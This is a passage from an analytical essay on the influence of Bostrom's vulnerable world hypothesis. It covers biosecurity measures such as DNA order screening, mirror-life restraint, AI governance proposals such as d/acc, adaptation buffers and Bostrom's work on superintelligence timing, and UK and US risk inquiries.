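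Early warning has to lead to protection, and vaccines may arrive too late. Esvelt therefore wants comfortable respirators for the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, along with better ventilation and lights that kill airborne germs without harming people. He puts the cost of a stockpile for essential workers, about one-seventh of the population, at less than $300 per person. If that means $300 for each worker, equipping one-seventh of humanity would cost about $340 billion once, compared with over $1 trillion every year for Bostrom's surveillance tags. But the cheap, reliable respirator in this plan did not exist when Esvelt wrote, and scientists still had to test whether the lights were safe at high intensities and how well they prevented transmission.

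*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which Esvelt co-wrote, developed the plan further. It describes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which a highly lethal and contagious disease kills essential workers or frightens them into staying home, and a "Stealth" pandemic, in which an apparently mild infection causes severe harm years later. Losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser could by itself starve 3 billion people, more than a third of humanity and well above Bostrom's 15 percent threshold.

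They put the annual chance of a natural Wildfire pandemic at no more than 0.1 percent. If the genetic blueprint for such an agent became public and unscreened DNA remained widely available, they think the annual chance of a deliberate release could be anywhere from a few percent to a little over 10 percent. At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one release in 50 years would be about 64 percent, and at 10 percent it would be over 99 percent. They also write that, partly because of advances in AI, it would be surprising if people never learned to build both kinds of agent.

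This comes very close to Bostrom's hypothesis but differs on how to prevent the devastation. Bostrom thinks the world has to leave the semi-anarchic default condition, whereas Gopal and colleagues think countries can prevent collapse with respirators, clean air and early warning, even if attackers are not caught. In Bostrom's terms, an affordable defence would remove that vulnerability without near-perfect policing.

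Their plan still involves some monitoring of people. In a Stealth pandemic, officials would have to find and test infected travellers, and many people might refuse to believe that a disease without symptoms was dangerous. In his 2022 paper, Esvelt also asks intelligence agencies to identify extremist groups that would welcome mass death and to monitor their links with people who have the relevant skills. This monitoring is close to Bostrom's milder idea of watching "individuals of heightened concern", and could miss a lone attacker with no such links.

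| Purpose | Bostrom | Esvelt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous knowledge scarce | Limit access to some information and instruments | Ban experiments that identify pandemic viruses |
| Control materials | Leave DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies | Screen every order and every synthesis machine |
| Stop attackers | Check laboratory staff; at the extreme, monitor everybody | Monitor extremist groups and their links to skilled people |
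| Limit the damage | Speed up protective technology, such as outbreak monitoring | Sequence wastewater, stockpile respirators, clean indoor air |

### Shared ancestry

Despite these similarities, *Delay, Detect, Defend* does not mention Bostrom, the vulnerable world hypothesis or black balls in its text or notes, and neither does the main text of the 2023 paper. The proposals in both papers count as parallel measures on the scale used for other evidence of influence.

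The two papers probably resemble each other because they drew on a common source. Both cite Torres on people who would destroy the world, and both cite *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but their article appeared before he circulated his working paper, so the hypothesis cannot have been its source.

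Biosecurity researchers have used some of Bostrom's other ideas more widely. He introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for true information that could cause harm if it spread, and Esvelt used it in the title of a 2018 article. The 2023 paper cites an essay that treats the synthesis of horsepox as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse. These examples show some influence on how biologists discuss secrecy, but neither concept depends on the claim that the world is vulnerable by default.

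Millett and Snyder-Beattie also raise the possibility that states might develop existentially dangerous weapons, a danger that Esvelt plays down. They found no evidence that any state weapons programme had directly tried to do so, but thought that deterrence could give states a reason to, which would be a Type-2a vulnerability. Esvelt considers such weapons almost useless to powerful states, because they spread slowly and cannot reliably spare the attacker's own people. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Esvelt discusses, as do Gopal and colleagues, shows that a state may pursue them anyway.

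### Screening DNA orders

Bostrom's partial measures overlap most with ordinary biosecurity policy on DNA synthesis. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with known hazards and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of one industry group did this voluntarily, and Esvelt estimated in 2022 that they supplied about 80 percent of the world market. He thought universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold, though it would not stop well-resourced groups that could make their own DNA.

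Bostrom would limit DNA synthesis to a few companies. Esvelt expects small synthesis machines to spread to many laboratories, and wants each one to work only with a secure connection to an outside screening service. His SecureDNA project encrypts orders so that the service can check them without reading them. A scientist who discovered a new hazard could privately ask the service's curators to add it to the screening list, hidden among harmless decoys. This partly resolves Szilard's dilemma, because the scientist could help block the danger without announcing it.

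Screening also creates a need for secrecy, since publishing a flaw in the software could help an attacker. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, argues that people who find such flaws should not publish them before a fix exists, set impossible deadlines, demand a reward, test a system without permission, or create a real hazard to prove their point. He calls for a reliable system for reporting flaws. His argument depends only on the common view that dangerous materials should stay in the right hands, so it is not evidence of Bostrom's influence.

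Government rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are also best treated as parallel to Bostrom's argument rather than as a result of it. The American government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, eight years before his working paper. A White House framework published in 2024 tied federal research funding to buying synthetic DNA from providers that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty.

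### Mirror life as a test case

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. Slides published by the US National Academies define mirror life as organisms built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made such an organism, but the slides describe mirror bacteria as among the simplest that could be viable.

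For years, mirror life seemed a promising goal. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 article by Ornes in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that biologists at a 2019 meeting of the US National Science Foundation recommended funding the first steps towards creating it. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology. In 2019, Open Philanthropy also began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, including work on whether mirror life was dangerous. By 2024, Ornes writes, many of the people at the National Science Foundation meeting had changed their minds.

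In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) publicly warned against creating mirror organisms. They had come to fear that natural predators could not control these organisms and that immune systems might not recognize them. According to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most of the scientists involved had started out sceptical. The geneticist George Church had said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he signed the warning.

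It remains uncertain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. A commenter under *Biological risk from the mirror world* saw a less than 1 percent chance that a mirror bacterium would be a meaningfully worse human pathogen than its natural counterpart, because the immune system can make antibodies against many unnatural substances. Even if the commenter is right about people, this estimate does not cover other species.

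No prominent participant in the debate appears to have called mirror life a black ball. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) says the 2024 warning was about an "existential risk to humanity", the older and more common term. The case still fits the improved version of Bostrom's urn, in which people can feel a ball before they draw it. It also supports Ćirković's view that experts can map some dangers in advance, since they recognized this one while the technology was still far away.

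The type of vulnerability mirror bacteria would represent depends on when somebody created them. If the scientists of 2019 had succeeded before anyone noticed the danger, the result could have been a Type-0 accident. Now that scientists know of the risk, a laboratory that went ahead to beat its rivals would be closer to a Type-2a case. The vulnerability would become Type-1 only if mirror bacteria eventually became easy enough for a small group to make.

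Scientists have so far shown the clearest restraint. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than expected. In June 2026 some scientists were still campaigning to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. *The Economist* called for limits to be set before the technology exists, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (2026).

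Binding rules on mirror life seem to be at an early stage. In November 2026, the research organization RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which explains the subject to officials who may be new to it. RAND describes the policy discussions as "emerging" and says scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

Mirror life is a good example of the selective restraint Bostrom favours, so it does not contradict his pessimism about halting nearly all invention. It does count against the more general pessimism that scientists will pursue any discovery within reach, a view encouraged by the image of prospectors grabbing for gold and citations.

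Mirror life is also an unusually easy case because it is years away and researchers can seek new medicines from individual mirror molecules without building a living mirror cell. They still have to decide how far that research can go before it makes building the cell too easy, a problem Bostrom represents with strings between the balls. Biologists declared a moratorium on some genetic engineering in the 1970s and resumed the work under safeguards after a conference at Asilomar in California, but mirror life may require a pause with no agreed end.

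An agreement not to make mirror bacteria would be harder to maintain as the technology improved. Suppose that, once the bacteria are feasible, each capable laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making them despite the warnings. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one does so within 20 years is about 10 percent. With 500, it is over 99.9 percent. An agreement among leading scientists might be enough with five laboratories, but with 500, governments would have to control the materials or enforce a ban in every country with a capable laboratory.

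## How has AI governance writing used the argument?

Mirror bacteria would be a clear target for a government ban, but AI is harder to fit into Bostrom's scheme because it has three roles in the 2019 paper. It could be a black ball, help people find or use other black balls, or do the surveillance that near-perfect preventive policing depends on. Bostrom is best known for his writing on AI, but this paper mentions it only in a few examples and footnotes.

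### Three roles for AI

Bostrom comes closest to calling AI a black ball in a footnote. There he describes a race to build superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) in which the leader must launch too early or be overtaken.

Suppose the leader's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now, and a 2 percent chance after another year of safety work. If the leader waits, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival launches first with a system that has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting therefore carries a total risk of 16.4 percent, so even a developer who cared only about safety would launch now. An agreement that made everybody wait would reduce the risk to 2 percent.

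This makes the race a Type-2a vulnerability, and the main remedy is global governance. Bostrom wants world institutions to be able to "regulate development races", among other things. Freedom tags would do little good, because the dangerous actors are a few large organizations rather than unknown individuals. But AI could also fit his other types. If developers cooperated perfectly but still launched a fatal system because they thought it was safe, the disaster would be Type-0. If anybody could build such a system at home, the vulnerability would be Type-1, and governments would again have to police everyone.

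AI could be dangerous in this way without being superintelligent. Bostrom lists AI with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as a technology that might create a "safe first strike". He also cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

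AI's second role is to speed up the discovery of other dangerous technologies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In terms of the urn, people would draw the same balls in a tenth of the time. If a government needs five years to respond to a new weapon, it would have to cope with fifty years' worth of other inventions in the meantime, instead of five. The speedup matters most for dangers that people can defend against only if they have time to prepare.

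The High-tech Panopticon depends on AI's third role. Watching all 7.6 billion people around the clock, with one officer per wearer in eight-hour shifts, would take about 23 billion officers, three times the population. Software that picks out suspicious clips could reduce this to a few million. The system would also make encryption almost irrelevant, because the tags would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

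Progress in AI may therefore strengthen the case for the general measures by making a black ball more likely and surveillance more effective, but it would also weaken the case by making a lasting tyranny easier to establish.

### Judging the hypothesis before applying it to AI

Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through worries about superintelligence. He understands the temptation, given Bostrom's reputation and how much people now discuss AI, but wants readers to judge the hypothesis on its own merits first. The question of whether cheap recipes for catastrophe exist would arise even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

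He also believes that disagreement about this question underlies many arguments about existential risk from AI and biology. Two people might agree that an AI system will do exactly what its user asks. One believes in the Friendly World Hypothesis and so expects a malicious user to get little from the system that could end civilization. The other thinks the world is vulnerable and expects somebody to get a recipe for ruin from it. They could argue for a long time about how obedient the system is without discovering why they disagree.

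Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to discover and create new kinds of phenomena, governed by rules nobody yet suspects. If so, past experience may be a poor guide to what such a system could find, but that is no reason to assume its discoveries would be destructive.

This leads Nielsen to broaden the alignment problem, which usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He would instead align a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development. A solution would cover synthetic biology as well as AI. Proposals for "provably safe" AI seem to him to work only if good actors build the systems, so he considers provably beneficial surveillance as an alternative.

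Nielsen explores one of the hypothesis's policy conclusions without endorsing Bostrom's version. He calls the general measures an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects that there are other solutions.

He also writes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies. If he is right, publicizing a possible black ball can attract people to it even when the warning contains no technical secrets.

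### Protective technology first

Most writers on AI policy who want something milder than the general measures can find it in the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom's own paper discusses. He addresses the principle to researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators who care altruistically about long-term outcomes. He also answers the common excuse that somebody else will build a dangerous technology anyway. He argues that a scientist whose work made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting their time, and that if the work does bring the date forward, even a month could matter, because each month without a defence may carry its own risk.

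Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and colleagues (2022) turned this into a more practical rule in *Differential Technology Development*. They ask governments and funders to look at how technologies affect one another, instead of judging each one separately, and to influence the order in which they arrive. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous in itself.
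- Defensive technologies reduce the harm that another technology can do.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels.

The category of substitutes is a useful addition because people may be more willing to give up a dangerous technology if they can get the same benefits elsewhere. The rule also remains useful after a harmful technology has started to spread, whereas Bostrom's image of a ball that nobody can put back suggests that it would then be too late. Someone could support the policy that Sandbrink and colleagues adopt without believing the vulnerable world hypothesis.

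AI is hard to fit into their categories of dangerous and defensive technology, because a system that finds flaws in software helps a company repair its programs and also helps a criminal break into them. Since the danger and the defence are the same invention, a developer can't invent the defence first, but it can give the system to people who maintain important software some months before everyone else.

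Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin focuses mainly on speeding up protection, such as secure software and defences against airborne disease, rather than slowing down dangerous research. Unlike Bostrom, he also requires that the protection not concentrate power. This would rule out a worldwide surveillance network, which might count as protective technology under Bostrom's principle.

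Decentralized defence may not be enough if AI advances too quickly. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered legal liability for harm done with AI and, in case that was insufficient, a stronger measure that would require large-scale AI hardware to get regular authorization from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could withhold authorization to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This is much narrower than world government and would not affect ordinary computers. But it still requires some of the global governance that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world would need, which suggests that the moderate approach cannot entirely avoid the problem of coordination.

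Nielsen sees considerable overlap between Buterin and Bostrom, and thinks neither explains how to make protective technology the profitable choice in general. Markets supply too little safety because it is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Nielsen welcomes Buterin's work on new ways to fund such goods. The rule proposed by Sandbrink and colleagues also leaves the incentive problem unsolved, since a responsible funder can use it to decide what to support, but a company in a race has little reason to follow it.

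As one remedy, Nielsen considers an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. If an AI product earns its maker $10 million but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, and a tax of that size would make the product unprofitable. Suing the company after a disaster would not work as well, because no company could pay $10 trillion.

The right tax depends on a chance that is difficult to estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the tax should be only $1 million, and the company should sell the product. Nielsen notes that present harms, such as misinformation, differ from future ones, and that a fair tax would have to account for the benefits AI brings to people who do not pay for it. He would also tax companies for harm done with open-source models they release. A project run by anonymous volunteers with no money would be much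 harder to tax, and he leaves that case for separate analysis.

### Restricting AI or adapting to it

The closest counterpart to Bostrom's Type-1 problem in AI policy is the debate about misuse. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an argument she considers common in AI safety circles. According to this argument, as AI gets better at programming and scientific research, it could make attacking critical infrastructure or releasing new biological weapons much easier, and enough people would want to do so. The usual conclusion is that governments should restrict the most capable systems to a few actors, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

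Like a Type-1 vulnerability, this reasoning combines a destructive capability, easy access to it and a group of people whom punishment will not deter. It is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis because it concerns the foreseeable abilities of AI rather than everything people might invent. It doesn't depend on the urn metaphor, and people could arrive at it without having read Bostrom.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objects to nonproliferation and prefers to use "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, defines an adaptation buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Toner argues that society should use that time to become more resilient, and she calls this strategy more realistic and "less authoritarian" than nonproliferation.

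Her strategy is compatible with Bostrom's account, in which a vulnerability closes once people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. She and Bostrom differ more over what to expect. An adaptation buffer is valuable only if people can put a defence in place before the buffer ends. Bostrom worries about technologies for which defence always remains harder than attack, and for those a buffer would only postpone the disaster.

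Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls also block beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, and they want it to complement controls rather than replace them. For a water company facing AI-assisted hackers, adaptation could mean keeping the pumps' controls off the internet, repairing software flaws quickly and practising running the pumps by hand. The company could do all of this without knowing who the attackers are or which model they used.

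In a related argument, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with uranium. It accepts that people may misuse AI, but argues that extraordinary government action is extremely burdensome. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken treaties, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay argues that nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

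Bostrom's easy-nukes story removes that bottleneck. He and the essay agree that controls on materials work only when the materials are scarce. But Bostrom takes the failure of ordinary controls as a reason to consider far more intrusive ones, while the essay takes the cost of enforcement as a reason to set a high bar for intervening at all. The better lesson depends on how much damage would follow if governments did not intervene, which the comparison with uranium doesn't show.

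The disagreement matters most in practice for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy and modify the model. The developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it could withdraw a service run on its own machines. Drawing a ball from the urn, which cannot be undone, is therefore more like publishing a model than inventing one, since a company that has built a dangerous model can still decide not to release it.

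How long a buffer lasts depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. If they catch up within months, a capability that only a few companies' systems have in spring may be available to anyone by winter, which leaves little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. That would justify the part of the Type-1 worry that concerns access.

How much damage follows from access also depends on whether people use ordinary defences, which may still work. Suppose a buffer lasts six months and, every two months, half of the organizations still exposed to a software flaw repair it. One in eight of those exposed at the start will still be exposed when the buffer ends.

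Attacks on those organizations could cause a great many thefts and some serious blackouts, but would probably fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Stopping nearly all attackers would not be enough if a pathogen needed only one release.

Cyberattacks are also a poor guide to how many people want to destroy civilization. Bostrom notes in a footnote that hackers have some of the motives he expects in the apocalyptic residual, including extortion, ideology and curiosity. But because hacking does so much less harm, he thinks far fewer people would surely be willing to use nuclear weapons than to hack.

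### What Bostrom has written since

Bostrom's later work on AI governance moves away from the institutions he discussed in 2019. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) asks who should own and control the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. He proposes one or more companies that operate under the laws of a host country and sell shares to people and governments around the world. He says this is already close to the status quo, and that people who favour it should resist proposals such as nationalization.

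Part of Bostrom's argument concerns fairness. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American government project would give the other 95.8 percent no ownership. Bostrom compares this with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same share, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. The American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, while global share ownership today scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is modest, and in both cases most of humanity would have little influence.

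Bostrom still allows for regulation, safety standards and international agreements, to the extent that they are desirable and feasible. But he doubts that international bodies could act quickly enough, and he considers the prospect of China, the United States and others closing their own projects in favour of a joint one "quite remote". In 2019 he had argued that institutions should start early because cooperation takes so long. By 2025 he cited that slowness as a reason to rely on existing institutions, such as company law and property rights.

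One of Bostrom's technical proposals shows how his concern has shifted. It is meant to protect an AI company's foreign investors by discouraging the American government from seizing the company. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and AI data centres would keep running only while enough of them sent regular approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, at least six would have to withhold approval to shut the data centres down. Buterin's authorization scheme works in a similar way but is meant to buy time in a dangerous period.

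Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, departs further from the usual picture of a black ball. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is developed safely. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

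In the next model, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if they launch now, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 afterwards. The best length of time to wait is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)], or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the results for several cases.

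| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's models, waiting is worthwhile when it improves safety enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. He adds several refinements, including the possibility that researchers learn much faster once they have the finished system to study. The best choice is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

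These results depend on counting only the interests of people now alive. Someone who also gave weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent would accept much less risk. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left this wider analysis for future work. A reply under the paper's LessWrong copy, apparently also his, says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered.

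The 2019 paper had already allowed for this reasoning in a footnote on what Bostrom called the "bleeding world hypothesis". If somebody cares a lot about existing people, who are steadily dying of age and disease, the harm from natural causes may outweigh the danger from new technology. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people die in 20 years, roughly the number in his definition of devastation. Civilization survives because others are born, but that does not help those who die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in effect examines this exception at length.

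Bostrom's change of emphasis is clearer on global control. In 2019 he said almost nothing about the downsides of strong governance because he thought they were well known. In 2026 he lists 14 ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, including that enforcing it would require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a more totalitarian direction. He also warns that a tightly enforced world ban might become permanent, while a loosely enforced one would leave development to the least cooperative states. He had long taken the danger of tyranny seriously, and told UnHerd that a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" nobody could overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe. But in 2026 he gives that danger more weight as an objection to a particular policy.

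He still sees a possible role for international restraint. If American and Chinese projects were about equally close to building dangerous systems, he thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He also still fears the kinds of danger described in the 2019 paper. He writes that AI short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, and he expects existential risk from technologies other than AI to increase. In his 2026 interview with Gulan Media, he did not reject the vulnerable world idea when asked about it.

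Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 one cites *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom has not retracted the hypothesis, but he no longer uses it to argue about AI, and he has become more cautious about the global controls it seemed to favour. He also hopes that a well-aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help prevent wars, which might provide the protection he had earlier expected from policing and world governance. But somebody would have to control a system that powerful, or trust it to act alone, and either way it would still need oversight.

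Readers have taken Bostrom's 2026 paper as a policy recommendation, much as they did the Panopticon, although he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, under a heading containing the words "we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström counts it as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This criticism is the opposite of the one Bostrom faced in 2019, when critics accused him of wanting too much control over technology.

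## Did the argument influence governments and public bodies?

There is little evidence that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* changed what any government did. Since 2019, politicians in several places have taken more interest in catastrophic risk, and some of their advisers know Bostrom or his work. But he and many others had been writing about existential risk since 2002, so official interest in the subject doesn't show that anybody used this paper.

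### What do the citation counts show?

Ćirković called the paper "widely cited" in 2025, but citation counts vary by source. EconPapers listed 14 citations of Bostrom's article on 26 July 2025, but it mainly indexes economics, so it would miss most citations by philosophers and biologists. *Nick Bostrom*, a profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, lists 80.

The profile is undated, but it includes works from 2022, so it dates from that year or later. It also includes, under Bostrom's name, a paper on damage caused by fracture fluid, presumably written by an oil engineer. The figures are more reliable for comparing his works than as exact totals.

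| Work by Bostrom, alone or with others | Year | Citations in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 611 |
| *Existential Risks* | 2002 | 351 |
| *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* | 2013 | 323 |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | 2019 | 80 |
| *Information Hazards* | 2011 | 57 |
| *The Unilateralist's Curse* | 2016 | 22 |

The 2013 article has four times as many citations as the 2019 one, but it has been out for six more years. If the counts date from 2022, the older article averaged about 36 citations a year and the newer one about 27. If they date from 2025, the averages are about 27 and 13. The newer article was therefore cited either about three-quarters or about half as often per year as the older one.

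The fields the citations come from are even harder to identify. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 profile based on the open database OpenAlex, lists 47 papers by Bostrom and about 3,100 citations to them, counting only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. It assigns 22 of the 47 papers to astronomy and astrophysics and only five to sociology and political science. These figures cover all his work, so they don't show who took up the hypothesis. The astronomy label probably includes papers on human extinction, so even a breakdown for the 2019 article might mislead.

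Every citing work adds one to the citation count, however it uses the paper. The count gives equal weight to Liedo and Rueda's footnote in an article about a different kind of vulnerability, Ćirković's whole article, Hobson and Corry's attack on planetary surveillance, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's use of the urn to name a type of risk. None of the four works urges governments to adopt the general measures. Scholarly indexes also cover official documents poorly, so a ministry could rely on Bostrom without adding to the count.

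### The House of Lords inquiry

In October 2020 a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for risks. The Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* describes the inquiry's scope as severe and existential risks, including pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather. The committee found the government poorly prepared for unlikely disasters with severe effects. It published its report on 3 December 2021, and a response followed on 17 March 2022, according to the tracking site Parallel Parliament.

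This inquiry is a good place to look for Bostrom's influence on British policy because researchers on existential risk were well represented in it. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that its founder, Martin Rees, and one of its affiliates, Des Browne, sat on the committee. Two of its staff gave oral evidence, and others sent a written submission.

General web searches turn up no British committee record that names the paper or mentions Bostrom's black ball. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because search engines index long transcripts unevenly and a witness can describe an argument without giving its title. The result also can't be extended to the US Congress, the European Union or the OECD, which keep their own records.

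A search for Bostrom's name alone, by contrast, finds too much. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015), for example, lists him as a witness before the Digital Skills Committee on 22 July 2014, four years before he circulated the working paper. Searches for "vulnerable world" and "blackball" can also return unrelated documents, because the first is an ordinary phrase and the second means to vote against admitting somebody to a club.

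The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records some related ideas from a committee session on technology on 13 January that year. Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, compared AI to the steam engine. He suggested that a committee meeting 200 years earlier might have worried about exploding engines and missed the industrialization of warfare, rapid urbanization and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to begin with bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask which technologies made them more likely. This approach is quite different from that of the urn image, which suggests examining inventions one at a time.

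Simon Beard, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, complained that the national assessment considered only the immediate future. Beard thought some technological risks needed action long before they reached their full extent, which is close to Bostrom's case for early preparation. But Beard also wanted "less of a security mindset" and more outside scrutiny, because the government keeps the full assessment secret. This is closer to Hobson and Corry's position than to any plan for stronger policing.

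### Following one citation to the recommendations

The centre's written submission comes closest to a usable mention of Bostrom. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, of 28 January 2021, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues set out the centre's views. Parliament published it as evidence, so it does not represent the committee's opinion. It cites Bostrom only once, for a definition of existential risk from his 2013 article, and does not mention the urn, the hypothesis or the general measures.

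The omission probably wasn't due to ignorance. Bostrom thanked Matthijs Maas, one of the five people who prepared the submission, for his comments on the working paper. Another of the five, Tom Hobson, criticized the hypothesis in print two years later.

Avin and colleagues make little use of the citation in their submission. They first define global catastrophes, which some writers say must kill 10 percent of humanity and others only 10 million people. (Bostrom's threshold for devastation is more than 100 times the lower figure.) They then use Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They call both categories "extreme risks" and use that term in most of the remaining text.

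Their analysis comes instead from a 2018 article by Avin and others, which divides a catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the human body, travels through transport networks, and becomes a catastrophe if nobody contains it in time.

They therefore recommend regular horizon-scanning, risk assessment at the start of technology projects, more resilient power and food systems, and an early British lead on arms control for military AI. They cite Bostrom in one sentence, only for a definition, and none of the recommendations depends on it.

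In their submission, Avin and colleagues call it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards such as asteroids or new technologies, because the danger depends on the society they affect. An earthquake, for example, is a serious risk only where it can bring down important infrastructure. This argument counts against the black-ball image, though not against Bostrom's precise hypothesis.

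They are also more cautious about global governance, asking the committee to weigh the merits of putting new technologies under a single international institution against problems of power, inclusiveness and brittleness. If ministers had accepted all of this advice, the centre could have claimed some influence, but that would not have shown that the vulnerable world hypothesis influenced them.

### American and United Nations reports

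In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Researchers at RAND did much of the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) published it in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* as commissioned research that need not reflect the official views of the Department of Homeland Security.

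RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade. Two of the four factors it identifies, the rate and nature of technological change and the maturity of global governance, closely resemble Bostrom's concerns, but its summary and recommendations do not mention him. The other two, failure to advance human development and interactions among the hazards, are not central to his argument.

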